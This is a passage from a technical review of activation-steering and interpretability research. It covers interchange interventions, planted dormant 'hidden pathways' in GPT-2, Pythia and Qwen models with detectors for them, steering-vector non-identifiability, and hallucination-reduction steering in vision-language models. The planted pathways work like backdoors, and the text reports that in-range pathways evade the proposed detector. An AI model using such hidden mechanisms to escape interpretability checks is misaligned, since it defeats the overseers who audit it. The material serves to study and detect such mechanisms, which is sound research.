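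That objection is weaker for GPT-2, which on average gives the correct name odds of about 33 to 1 before the intervention. Removing 46.7% of the log-odds would reduce this to roughly 6 to 1, a large shift for one component. Makelov and colleagues add that several components normally contribute to a decision, so three shifts of this size would reverse it. The low accuracy also does not explain why changing one direction has an effect when replacing all 3,072 values has none.

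Wu and colleagues also argue that the null-space test would reject a direction everyone considers genuine. In the three-unit network, the direction (0, 0, 1) has a part (0, 0.4, 0.2) outside the null-space, and patching along that part alone moves the output only from 1 to 1.8. The change is this small because the patching formula assumes a vector of length one, and this vector has length 0.45. After rescaling, the output moves all the way to 5. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling should widen the gap, but here it closes it. Even after rescaling, the test cannot distinguish the genuine direction from the dormant construction, which would also pass because a network with a single output has only one direction outside the null-space. Makelov and colleagues note that the labels are artificial in this toy network, since a rotation of the hidden units makes the "illusory" direction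 the faithful one. The example explains the mechanism well but cannot settle who is right about real models.

The two groups also disagree about factual recall. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions that change the completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from Paris to Rome, and the effect vanished without the null-space part. Wu and colleagues point out that each direction was fitted to one pair of facts and tested on the same pair, so it may only encode "return the other answer". This is a fair criticism of the experiment as evidence about where a model stores facts. It also fits Makelov and colleagues' warning, because the search appeared to succeed despite this flaw.

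### Planting hidden pathways in language models

Neither group could check its interpretation against a known answer, because nobody knows in advance which successes in a real model depend on a hidden pathway. To address this, in September 2026 Liu and Chen added such pathways themselves to four text-only models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The full study covers 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, each a combination of model, task, edited position and type of pathway.

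Each of the two main tasks has two possible answers. In the gender task, the model continues a sentence such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". In the agreement task, it continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". Paired prompts differ in one respect ("king" or "queen", "key" or "keys"), and an intervention on one prompt should make the model give the other prompt's answer.

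Each planted unit reads the input of a feed-forward network some layers after the edit. It computes

a = ReLU(u·x − b)

where x is that input, u is a chosen direction, and the threshold b is slightly higher than the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore exactly zero on every prompt, and the model's answers stay as they were. It fires only if an intervention pushes x further along u than any prompt does. Liu and Chen planted 24 units per configuration. Half read directions in which natural inputs vary strongly, so that an edit can trigger them by overshooting. The others read directions in which natural inputs hardly vary, as in the dormant construction of Makelov and colleagues. They sent the output of these units to four kinds of place:

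- "Silent" pathways write to the output through new units.
- "Hijack" pathways add their signal to one existing neuron.
- "Distributed" pathways spread it over 64 existing neurons.
- "In-range" pathways spread it over 128 existing neurons and clip each one to its natural range, so that only the combination of values is unusual.

Running every intervention twice, once with the planted pathways on and once with them off, provides the ground truth. An intervention is a wrong-mechanism success if it produces the intended answer with the pathways on but the answer flips with them off. Suppose the intended answer is "she", and an edit gives it a lead of 2 in log-odds with the pathways on. If "she" still leads by 1.5 with them off, the model's own computation was sufficient. If "he" leads by 1 instead, the planted pathways were responsible. Liu and Chen also label a case "pathway-dominated" when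 the pathways supply more than half of the lead, whether or not the answer flips.

### Distance from the manifold picks the wrong cases

Liu and Chen scored each successful intervention on several measures and asked whether wrong-mechanism successes score higher than genuine ones. They report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the measure tends to give genuine successes the higher scores.

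The nearest-neighbour distance and the local-PCA residual, both measured at the edited layer, score 0.21 to 0.46 on the gender task and at most 0.62 across both tasks and all four models. On the gender task, the interventions that gave the right answer through a planted pathway were therefore closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the decision through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change. Reversing the scores would not give a usable detector, because the values for the Pythia models on the agreement task lie on both sides of 0.5.

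The same distances are better at identifying pathway-dominated cases among all interventions, successful or not. Nearest-neighbour distance does this with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.84. It responds to large disturbances, many of which never produce the intended answer. It showed a related weakness in a preliminary test on a small synthetic classifier, where a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful cases also flagged 95% of edits that lay in the null space and changed nothing.

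Other measures at the edited layer were erratic. Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.28 to 0.82. An algorithm from Grant and colleagues, which adds the off-manifold part of an edit to natural activations and checks whether the output changes, ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

### Hidden-Pathway Contribution

Liu and Chen's alternative, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), tests what happens after the edit. It asks how much of the decision would remain if later neurons could take only the values they take in natural runs with the same answer. It has four steps:

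1. For each answer, run the natural prompts that lead to it and record the range of every feed-forward neuron after the edited layer, at the last token. The range runs from the 0.1th to the 99.9th percentile.
2. Run the model with the edit. Note the answer and its lead over the alternative, LD (the difference in log-odds).
3. Run the edited model again and force each of those neurons into its range for that answer. Do this layer by layer, so that later layers receive corrected inputs, and note the new difference LD_clamped.
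4. Divide the lost lead by the typical natural lead:

HPC = max(0, sign(LD) × (LD − LD_clamped)) / median|LD|

where the median is over natural prompts. If "she" leads by 3 after the edit, "he" leads by 2 after clamping, and the natural median is 4, then HPC is 5/4, or 1.25. If the edit disturbed only directions that later layers ignore, clamping changes nothing that the edit caused, and HPC is close to zero. The test doesn't need to know which pathways are planted.

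Liu and Chen also tried two other versions of the clamp. One is stricter and silences only neurons that are almost never active for that answer. The other first projects each layer's activation onto the flat patch around its 30 nearest natural neighbours. For successful interventions, the table shows the range of average AUROCs over the four models and two tasks.

| Planted pathway | Nearest-neighbour distance | HPC, silencing inactive neurons | HPC, clamping all neurons | HPC, local projection and clamping |
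|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.21–0.61 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Hijack | 0.25–0.60 | 0.54–0.77 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Distributed | 0.23–0.62 | 0.51–0.73 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| In-range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.48–0.58 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

Clamping works well when individual neurons leave their usual range. The scores for silent pathways deserve little weight, because Liu and Chen defined the correct answer by switching the pathway off, and clamping a unit whose natural value is always zero does nearly the same thing. They call the first three types sanity checks for this reason. The figures are also averages over separate configurations. When Liu and Chen ranked the scores within each configuration and then pooled them all, the AUROC for clamping on GPT-2's gender task fell from 0.83–0.87 to 0.68–0.77.

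In-range pathways are the harder and more informative test. The pair (1, 5) from the earlier example of two nearly equal entries would pass a neuron-by-neuron check, and clamping would not change it. HPC with clamping scores only 0.39 to 0.70 on these pathways in the three larger models. In GPT-2 it scores 0.94 on agreement but 0.54 on gender. Local projection can detect an unusual combination, and it raises the scores to 0.73–0.85 in both Pythia models and to 0.85 for agreement in Qwen2.5-7B. It still fails on the gender task in Qwen2.5-7B (0.48) and GPT-2 (0.57), so a low HPC cannot rule out a hidden pathway.

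### Searches that find the pathways

DAS chooses a direction because patching along it gives the desired answers, so it may find a planted pathway if that is easier to use than the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen trained DAS with silent, hijack or distributed pathways present. On the gender task, 81–100% of its successes were pathway-dominated in every model. On the agreement task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2, where the natural signal is strong, but 17–26% in Pythia-1.4B, 46–47% in Pythia-6.9B and 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

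A direction learned in a model without hidden pathways can still trigger them when applied too strongly. Liu and Chen also trained DAS on the clean models and then applied its directions at 0.2 to 4 times their normal strength. In the Pythia models, 39–63% of the resulting gender successes were pathway-dominated. Similarly, people steering VLMs commonly raise α until a benchmark improves, although these experiments do not show that VLMs contain pathways of this kind.

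A further test excluded from the DAS search the 32 directions of greatest natural variation at the edited position, along with the direction DAS had found in the clean model. If these directions contain the genuine signal, any success must come from elsewhere. The restricted search still succeeded on 8–26% of gender examples, depending on the model, and at least 76% of those successes were pathway-dominated.

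Adding an on-manifold penalty to the training objective largely solved the problem for the ordinary search. The penalty is the downstream residual defined earlier, computed against natural runs with the intended answer. Liu and Chen tested it only on GPT-2, with an edit at layer 2 and pathways at layer 4. On the gender task with the three more visible types of pathway, the penalty lowered the success rate of DAS from 94–98% to 87–89%, and the pathway-dominated share of successes from 98.5–100% to 4.5–4.7%. The score thus fell by 6 to 11 points while the mechanism changed almost completely, so choosing by score alone would have selected the worse intervention.

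Adding the penalty to the restricted search lowered the success rate, for example from 66% to 17% with hijack pathways, but 92–100% of the remaining successes were still pathway-dominated. A penalty can steer training towards the natural mechanism only if the search has access to that mechanism. The penalty acts on later layers, whereas the counterfactual latent loss of Grant and colleagues acts on the edited activation itself.

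### Models without planted pathways

The benchmark shows that interventions use hidden pathways when researchers have planted them, but not whether ordinary models have any. Liu and Chen therefore applied HPC to the unmodified models and measured the share of successes with a value above 1, which means that clamping removed more than a typical natural lead. For full patches, mean-difference vectors and DAS, this share was at most 0.8% in GPT-2 and the Pythia models and zero in Qwen2.5-7B.

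The same threshold detected 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes that used the three more visible types of planted pathway, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways. The low rates in unmodified models are therefore good evidence that standard interventions on these tasks rarely depend on neurons outside their normal range, but almost no evidence about whether they depend on unusual combinations of normal values.

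The exception came from the restricted search in Qwen2.5-7B. When the search excluded only the direction of greatest variation and the clean DAS direction, 49 of its 154 successes on the agreement task (32%) had an HPC above 1. When it excluded four directions of variation instead of one, 47 of 155 did (30%). On the gender task, the shares were 14% and 12%. All of these cases occurred with edits at the last token, where full patches and mean-difference vectors produced no such cases. In Pythia-6.9B, the search that excluded one direction of variation had 2,232 successes over three tasks, and none had an HPC above 1.

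Liu and Chen call the Qwen cases candidates because there is no ground truth for an unmodified model. Later layers may also react to the clamping itself, which would distort the estimate. HPC can also be high without the answer changing, because it measures lost lead and these edits gave the answer an unusually large lead. If an edit produces a lead of 12, clamping reduces it to 7, and the natural median is 4, HPC is 1.25 although the clamped model still gives the same answer. Reporting how many answers flipped under clamping would show whether the decisions depended on the unusual activity.

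### What a test on a VLM would need

Liu and Chen's design relies on features of short text prompts that a VLM experiment would have to replace. Computing time is a lesser obstacle, since they ran all the main configurations of the three larger models on one graphics processor, at 2 to 12 minutes each.

The test would first need a task with two answers and pairs of images that differ in one respect. Deng and colleagues used photographs with and without an object, which would suit yes/no questions such as those in POPE. Free captions would not work without changes, because HPC compares an edited run with natural runs that gave the same answer, and two captions are rarely the same. To study captions, a researcher could limit the test to the point where the model either names an object or does not.

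The planted units need a threshold that no natural input exceeds. Liu and Chen could check this on all their prompts, which came from templates with a small set of nouns, places and verbs. Photographs vary much more, so a unit that doesn't fire on 1,000 benchmark pictures may fire on the next one. The experimenter would have to test the unit on held-out pictures and report how often it fires. Neuron ranges are hard to estimate for the same reason. With 1,000 pictures, the estimate of a neuron's 99.9th percentile depends on about one picture.

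HPC would also have to cover more of the model. Liu and Chen clamp feed-forward neurons only at the last token and acknowledge that this misses pathways through attention or at other positions. Steering a VLM often changes all 256 visual tokens, so a hidden pathway could become active at those tokens and send an ordinary-looking signal to the last one. Clamping at visual tokens requires deciding which natural values to compare, because the same position can show sky in one photograph and a dog in another. A range that covers both might be too wide to catch anything, while a range for dog tokens alone would require many examples from annotated images. Models like Qwen3-VL add image features again in the first few language-model layers, so the natural runs and the edited run must also handle these added features in the same way.

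Finally, the VLM benchmark should include in-range pathways that involve several tokens. Each visual token could then look normal by itself while the set matched no picture, as might happen when an experimenter moves every token towards the same centre. Local projection at each token would miss such a pathway, just as clamping each neuron misses an unusual combination of neurons. A detector would have to model the visual tokens jointly, and it could be tested on the planted pathways because their correct answers are known.

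## Why an equal score does not establish an equal mechanism

In GPT-2, Liu and Chen's penalty cost DAS little in score but changed the mechanism behind nearly all its successes. Interventions with exactly equal scores can differ just as much. The argument from a matched score to a shared mechanism has two premises:

1. Interventions A and B get the same score on a benchmark.
2. The score depends on the mechanism by which the edited model reaches its answers.

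Equal scores do not establish that A and B work by the same mechanism. The same mechanism gives the same score on the same items, but the conclusion requires the converse, that different mechanisms give different scores. A benchmark has too few possible scores for that. With 100 items there are 101 possible scores, but about 5 × 10²⁰ ways of getting exactly 80 items right.

Suppose intervention A fails on items 1 to 20 of a 100-item test and intervention B fails on items 21 to 40. Both score 80, but they agree on correctness only for the 60 items both get right. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on about 68 items (both right on 64 and both wrong on 4), so an observed agreement of 70 would be weak evidence that they have anything in common. Even two interventions that fail on the same 20 multiple-choice questions may produce different wrong answers.

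The scores may be equal only because of which items were sampled. If exactly one of A and B is correct on 40 of 100 items, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(0.4/100), or 6.3 points. Their true accuracies could easily be 10 points apart.

A matched score can be evidence for a shared mechanism without proving it. The strength of that evidence depends on how often edits with different mechanisms would match anyway. If edits with the same mechanism score within a point of each other 90% of the time, and edits with different mechanisms do so 30% of the time, a match triples the odds of a shared mechanism. But researchers often tune the steering strength α. If they tune it until two methods score the same, a match is nearly certain whether or not the methods share a mechanism, so it barely changes the odds. Unequal scores don't establish different mechanisms either,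 since one vector can work the same way at two strengths and still score differently.

### Six levels of matching

Two interventions can match in their scores, in their answers to each item, or in what happens inside the model. A claim about any of these needs its own evidence.

| What matches | Evidence needed | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | Both scores on the same items, with an interval for the difference | Which items each intervention gets right |
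| Item-by-item answers | Both answers to every item, and how often repeated runs of one intervention disagree | The probabilities behind the answers |
| Output probabilities | The whole distribution over next tokens, with the unedited model as a yardstick | The route by which the model reaches them |
| The edit itself | Length and direction of both edits at the same layer and token | What later layers do with any remaining difference |
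| Later computation | Effects of removing and restoring the same later components under both edits | Behaviour on other inputs |
| Response to further changes | The same change of prompt, answer format or next operation under both edits | Responses to changes nobody tried |

Identical edits to the same run guarantee a match at every other level, but very different edits can also have identical effects, because the difference between them may not affect later layers. Near equality at one level does not guarantee near equality at the next. For example, two edits may share most of their length but differ in the small component that affects later layers.

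The easiest way to improve on a total score is to compare results item by item, since researchers already have the answers. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) applied this method to scalar inferences, such as reading "some" as "not all". Uniform and graded steering both shifted the overall rate of such readings, but uniform steering raised the rate by similarly large amounts for most items, while the effects of graded steering varied with differences between items. The overall rates were not equal, so the study illustrates the method but is not an example of equal scores.

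### Different vectors with the same effect

The matrix W from the previous section, with rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), shows how different edits can have the same effect. Adding (1, 0, 0) to an activation raises the first output by 1, and so does adding (−4, 5, 0). The two vectors point in largely opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.62, but everything computed from W's output is the same for both. An experimenter who sees only the output therefore cannot determine which vector was added, and statisticians would call that vector non-identifiable.

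Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, extend this to text-only language models. For a small edit, the logits (the unnormalised log-probabilities of the next token) are approximately

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each logit changes with each entry of h. If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + βv₀ have the same effect for every number β, so infinitely many vectors fit the same behaviour.

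The algebra is sound, but how widely it applies depends on how many such v₀ exist. J changes from prompt to prompt, so the argument needs a v₀ that has no effect for any of them. A vocabulary also has more tokens than an activation has entries, so J need not have a null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the null space's size from the spread of activations over 200 prompts. They count 57 to 63 directions of appreciable variation among the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and treat the rest as having no effect on the output. But 200 prompts can reveal at most 200 such directions, and a direction along which natural activations hardly vary may still strongly affect the output, as hidden pathways illustrate. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions of little variation coincide with the null space of J.

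Venkatesh and Kurapath's behavioural tests cover five traits, including formality and sentiment, in Llama and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Automatic classifiers scored the generated text, and the paper reports differences as Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. Adding a random vector perpendicular to the steering vector v changed the trait scores little, with an average d of 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. They also compared difference-in-means vectors with the first principal component of the same activations. Cosine similarities between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet d never exceeded 0.26. A small d could also mean that neither vector did much, so each should also be compared with the unsteered model. In another test with varied prompts, d rose to about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The paper attributes this to classifier variance, but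 d already divides by the standard deviation.

The logits look much less alike than the trait scores. In Qwen, adding a perpendicular vector as long as v moved the logits 85–105% as far as steering with v had moved them in the first place. In Llama the range was 54–84%. (Some of this movement may be a shift common to all tokens, which would not affect the probabilities.)

Venkatesh and Kurapath nevertheless interpret the logits as evidence of equivalence, because the perpendicular addition moved them less than replacing v with a random vector of the same length did. In Qwen, the first distance was 0.67 to 0.73 times the second. A model that responded equally to every direction would give a ratio of about 1/√2, or 0.71, because the addition changes the edit by the length of v, while replacing v with a random, nearly perpendicular vector changes it by √2 times that length. Qwen's ratios are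 therefore what one would expect without any null space. Llama's ratios, from 0.47 to 0.68, are more compatible with one.

The experiments thus support a match in average trait scores but give evidence against a match in output probabilities. Even an exact null-space match would mainly undermine the claim that v is the model's only direction for formality. Vectors that differ only in a component with no effect on any later layer produce the same later computation, so evidence that two successful edits work differently has to come from elsewhere.

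### Writing a state into the model

Shih and colleagues at Stanford built a text-only task whose outputs differ depending on whether the model uses an edited value or merely favours an answer. The model reads a starting state and a list of moves, then writes down the state after each move. Each state has a visible part with four possible values and one hidden bit. The visible part depends only on which moves have occurred, but the hidden bit also depends on their order, so the model has to keep track of it. The researchers used two sets of rules, the groups Q₈ and D₈, which update the visible part identically but the hidden bit differently. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on the full sequence of states.

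To edit the hidden bit, they computed the average activation for each state at layer 12, at the token where the model had just written the bit. They then moved the activation by the difference between the averages for the two bit values, restricted to a subspace of 16 dimensions that they call a register:

h′ = h + P(μ(s̃) − μ(s))

Here s is the written state, s̃ is the same state with the hidden bit flipped, μ is the average activation for a state, and P is the projection onto the register. The printed text stays the same.

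Suppose the text shows a hidden bit of 1 and the edit writes 0. A model that uses the edited value will output 0 if the next move leaves the bit unchanged and 1 if the move flips it. An edit that only made "0" more likely would produce 0 in both cases.

The next bit matched the result of applying the move to the edited state in 80% of held-out cases for Q₈ and 91% for D₈, compared with about 2% for edits of the same rank elsewhere in the activation. When the researchers kept the edit and changed the move, answers fitted the actual move more often than the alternative, by 57 percentage points for Q₈ and 68 for D₈. They also inserted an activation from a real run in which a different move had followed. For Q₈, the model followed the current move in 80% of cases and the original continuation in 20%. The results also held in Mistral-7B, where agreement was 93% for Q₈ and 94% for D₈.

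Fine-tuning on the intermediate states was necessary. Models trained only on final answers stayed near chance. In every model, though, a simple classifier could read the bit from the edited token, because the bit is written in the token itself. Later computation therefore does not necessarily use a value that a classifier can read.

The same tests showed that similar successes relied on different later computation. For Q₈, blocking one attention connection in layer 22 removed 94% of the edit's effect. For D₈, blocking the same connection removed only 24%, and blocking a set of four removed 69%. Restoring the blocked signal brought the edit's effect back, while blocking matched connections from the visible part had almost no effect.

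### A function vector with a similar success rate

Shih and colleagues then steered the Q₈ model with a function vector, which consists of the averaged outputs of selected attention heads. They chose five heads, took the difference between the heads' average outputs for the two bit values, and added eight times that difference at the same layer and token as the register edit. This steering produced the intended next bit in 64.3% of 400 held-out cases.

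This is close to the register edit's 80%, but the gap of about 16 points is roughly five standard errors if one treats the results as independent samples. The experiment therefore compares two effective interventions whose scores do not match.

The edits differ considerably in length and direction. The function-vector edit was 2.19 times as long as the register edit, and the median cosine between them was 0.254. Only 5.7–13.4% of the function vector's energy was in the register subspace. Shih and colleagues conclude that the function vector does not directly write the register value.

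These figures do not rule out that the function vector writes to the register indirectly or in part. The function vector is 2.19 times as long as the register edit and has a cosine of 0.254 with it, so its component along the register edit's direction is about 0.56 times that edit's length. It therefore seems to contain a register write at roughly half strength, along with other large components. One could remove the register component and see whether the effect survives, or keep the function vector fixed and change the next move. The study reports neither test for the function vector, so it shows that the edits differ but not that the later computation does.

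### Comparing steering with the model's own activations

Shih and colleagues next tested whether a function vector recreates the activation a model naturally has when it performs a task. They used Qwen2.5-7B to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense and Llama-3.1-8B to translate English into Spanish. Each prompt had ten examples followed by a query. A second version of each prompt paired the same answers with the wrong inputs, which hid the task.

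The researchers edited the last token of the shuffled prompt and measured how much the log-probability of the right answer rose relative to an alternative. In the table, 1 is the gain from inserting the correct prompt's activations at the chosen layer and every later layer.

| Edit to the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activation at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at full length | 0.544 | 0.824 |
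| Function vector at natural length | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural change, stretched to the vector's length | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Function vector for a different task, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The vectors that worked were 77 times the median natural length in Qwen and 26 times in Llama, where natural length is the distance between the activations for the correct and shuffled prompts. An activation that the model produces on the correct prompt had almost no effect at that layer, while a much larger, unnatural displacement worked well. Success required the intended direction in Llama but not in Qwen, where a vector for another task worked at least as well as the right one.

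The important result is the difference in length. The failure at natural length adds less than it seems to, because an effect proportional to length would also be small there. Under that assumption, cutting Qwen's vector to 1/77 of its length would reduce the effect from 0.544 to 0.007, which is the observed value. The same calculation for Llama gives 0.032, compared with the observed 0.017.

Part of that difference may come from the choice of layer. The vectors average the outputs of attention heads in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama, but the researchers added them after layers 7 and 8, where steering was most effective. The unedited model writes this information several layers later, so we would expect the natural change to be small at the earlier point and copying it to do little. The researchers acknowledge that a natural task state could exist at another layer or position.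 Their results rule out the idea that these vectors restore the natural activation at the point of the edit.

In another experiment, the researchers added the vector as usual and then subtracted it at a later layer. For all 14 directions they tested, the task-specific effect survived only when they subtracted the vector late in the network. So the model did not quickly turn the vector into a lasting representation of the task.

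### Changing the answer format

Changing the answer format is another way to separate interventions that score alike. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, asked four text-only models to classify behaviour in a given situation as taboo, normal or expected. They computed difference-in-means vectors from prompts in which these labels had the letters A, B and C respectively, then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. A vector meant to move the answer from "taboo" to "expected" should favour whichever letter now stands for "expected" if it controls the judgement, but should still favour C if it controls the letter.

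The table shows how far steering moved the log-probability of the target relative to the option it was meant to replace. One column follows the original letters and the other follows the labels. The values are averages over models and label pairs, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

| Meaning of A, B, C | Movement towards the original letter | Movement towards the intended label |
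|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The original format could not show whether steering acted on the letters or the labels, because each label had a fixed letter there. In the other formats, steering mainly followed the letters. It clearly moved the output towards the intended label only where "taboo" or "expected" had kept its original letter. Reordering the options showed that the effect depended more on the letter than on its position in the list.

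The study also includes two interventions with matching scores. Gao and colleagues added vectors of equal length halfway through the models and at 62.5% of their depth. With the original letters, these raised the probability of the target relative to the alternative by 0.238 and 0.241, a difference well within the uncertainty. After the letters were reassigned, the halfway vector moved probability by 0.126 towards the intended label and 0.065 towards the old letter, while the deeper vector moved it by 0.032 and 0.130. The original scores alone would have given a researcher no reason to distinguish the two interventions. These figures are averages over four models that switched from the first pattern to the second at different depths, so they do not describe any one model.

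To find which part of a steering vector produced the letter effect, the researchers computed how the preference between letters responds to small changes in the activation. The most influential directions formed a subspace of 4 to 16 dimensions. The part of the steering vector inside this subspace had 15.4% of the squared length but kept 96.3% of the letter effect when added alone. The remaining part, with 84.6% of the squared length, kept 1.0%. Some concentration is expected because the researchers chose the subspace for its influence on the letters. However, random vectors in the same subspace had less than a twentieth of the effect, so the steering vector's direction within it also mattered.

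The 96.3% applies only to the letter effect. The part of the vector inside the subspace kept about 61% of the much smaller movement towards the intended label, and the rest kept about 35%. Removing the letter-related part therefore does not uncover a strong effect on the judgement. Likewise, a vector taken from the end of the scenario, before the model had seen the options, lost 98% of the letter effect without gaining an effect on the labels.

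The effect of steering does not always follow the letters. In Qwen, it tended to follow the labels when the researchers varied letters, option order and symbols together. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence implies another, the effect followed the letters in three models and again followed the labels in Qwen. On a third dataset, about whether actions are bad, acceptable or good, the average effect followed the labels in every reassignment. Shih and colleagues found a similar problem. When they assigned correct answers to arbitrary output labels, the effect of their function vectors did not follow the new assignment.

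Even without letters, the test format can change the result. In two Llama-2 models, Gao and colleagues tested published vectors for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The vectors slightly lowered the models' preference for sycophantic options in multiple-choice questions but raised ratings of sycophancy in free answers by 1.11 points on a scale from 0 to 10. A vector for refusing requests did well on multiple-choice questions but had no clear effect on free answers.

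The effect of a vector can also depend on which answer the model already prefers. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, built vectors from the difference between correct and wrong answers and tested them on Gemma-3-4B, again with text alone. Steering favoured whichever answer the model initially gave more probability, whether it was correct or wrong. On a benchmark where the model starts out mostly right, such a vector could raise the average probability of correct answers as much as one that supplies missing knowledge. Separate results for the questions where the model starts out wrong would show the difference.

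### When the score is enough

An engineer who wants fewer invented objects in captions may not care how an edit works. If the engineer's pictures and prompts resemble the benchmark's, the score predicts performance within sampling error, whatever the mechanism. Venkatesh and Kurapath concede something similar when they call the limitation they describe "representational, not functional".

That defence applies only to the behaviour and conditions the benchmark tests. The task score would not have shown the unequal damage to general text prediction in Aparin and Gaintseva's text-only experiments. A product may also use other answer formats, longer conversations or several edits at once. An engineer can test these by observing the model's behaviour, without examining its activations. A researcher who claims that a VLM stores the number of objects along a certain direction also has to show that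 later computation uses the edited number, for instance by asking the model to add two to it.

For POPE, an easy test would be to ask both "Is there a chair in the image?" and "Is the chair missing from the image?" An edit that helps the model recognise chairs should improve its answers to both questions, whereas one that only makes the model more likely to say "yes" would worsen its answers to the second question when the chair is present.

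## Vision-language interventions with nearly equal scores, compared

Published VLM studies contain several pairs of interventions with nearly equal scores. In some pairs, the outputs differ in ways the score does not reflect, and in one pair, the interventions make largely the same edit. None of the studies follows the edits through later layers, so their evidence about mechanism is indirect.

### Two ways to reduce hallucination

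VTI (Visual and Textual Intervention) and Nullu are both meant to reduce the number of invented objects in captions. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering* (2024), Liu, Ye and colleagues developed VTI after linking hallucination to unstable features in the image encoder. When they added noise to images, about 15% of the features varied strongly. Averaging the features over many noisy copies of an image reduced hallucination, although noise alone increased it.

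VTI imitates this averaging with a fixed vector. Liu and colleagues hide random patches of an image, average the encoder's activations over several such copies, and subtract the activations for the intact image. They do this for 50 examples, take the first principal direction of the differences, and add it to all tokens in every layer of the encoder. They steer the language model with a second vector, computed from pairs of captions for the same image, one accurate and one that a GPT model rewrote to include hallucinations. For each pair, they subtract the false caption's last-token activation from the accurate caption's, and they again take the first principal direction of the differences.

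*Nullu* also contrasts accurate and false descriptions of the same photograph, but averages the activations over all tokens. The k directions in which the two sets differ most form the columns of a matrix V. Nullu then changes the weights W of the feed-forward networks in selected layers to

W′ = (I − VVᵀ)W

For an activation written as a row x, the output xW′ equals x(I − VVᵀ)W. The original weights would produce the same output if the directions in V were first removed from x. Nullu therefore edits the weights but has the effect of a projection, although the residual stream still contains those directions, where other components can use them.

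### Shorter captions and different words

*Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* compares the two methods with a new one, MESA, on 1,000 photographs. MESA trains a small network to disturb the visual tokens so that the model's predictions resemble those it makes for degraded images. A second training term keeps the probabilities of less likely words close to their original values. The steering vector is the main direction of difference between the undisturbed and disturbed activations.

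The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5. Recall is the share of annotated objects that the captions mention. The "simpler" version of MESA uses fewer kinds of image degradation in training.

| LLaVA-1.5 | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i | Recall | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 48.8 | 13.4 | 77.7 | 98.7 |
| VTI | 40.7 | 12.0 | 75.1 | 80.3 |
| Nullu | 44.8 | 13.0 | 75.1 | 97.8 |
| MESA, simpler | 41.4 | 11.3 | 76.6 | 99.6 |
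| MESA, full | 31.0 | 8.6 | 75.8 | 93.5 |

VTI and Nullu have the same recall and differ by one point in CHAIR_i, but VTI's captions are 18% shorter. They differ by 4.1 points in CHAIR_s, or 1.9 standard errors if one treats the two sets of captions as independent. In Qwen-VL, the CHAIR_s scores are a little closer (31.4 for VTI and 34.2 for Nullu), and VTI's captions are again shorter (70.1 against 81.0). VTI and the simpler version of MESA have the closest CHAIR_s scores, only 0.7 points apart, yet the MESA captions are as long as the unsteered ones, so a score near 41 does not require shorter captions.

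To find out why VTI shortens captions, the researchers measured the end-of-text margin. A model stops writing when it selects a special end-of-text token. The margin at each step is the logit of the likeliest other token minus the logit of the end-of-text token:

margin = max z(y) − z(end), where y is any token except the end-of-text token

Suppose that after the fourth sentence of a caption, the most likely next word has a logit of 14 and the end-of-text token has a logit of 12. The margin between them is 2, so the model starts a fifth sentence. If steering changes the logits to 13 and 13.5, the margin becomes −0.5 and the caption ends. The model in these tests always chose the most likely token, so a lower margin affects the caption only where it falls below zero. A drop from 9 to 7 in the middle of a sentence, for example, would not change the caption.

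The researchers gave the steered and unsteered models the same caption to continue at every step, so that differences in earlier text could not affect the result. VTI's margin was consistently lower than the unsteered model's. For Nullu, they instead plotted each caption word's frequency against its frequency rank, both on logarithmic scales. Nullu's curve was flatter than the unsteered model's and had a higher tail, so it used common words less and rare words more.

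*Nullu* reports a related shift in word frequency but interprets it as a benefit. Words that correspond to the directions in V overlap with those LLaVA uses heavily when the image is distorted, presumably because the model then relies on what usually appears in text. On this view, Nullu works by suppressing these habitual words. The MESA paper treats the shift as an unwanted departure from the model's normal writing. Word counts cannot distinguish between these views, because suppressing a habit and disrupting word choice more generally could both flatten the curve. The MESA paper discusses the margin only for VTI and word frequencies only for Nullu, so VTI may change word choice as well.

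### How much early stopping explains

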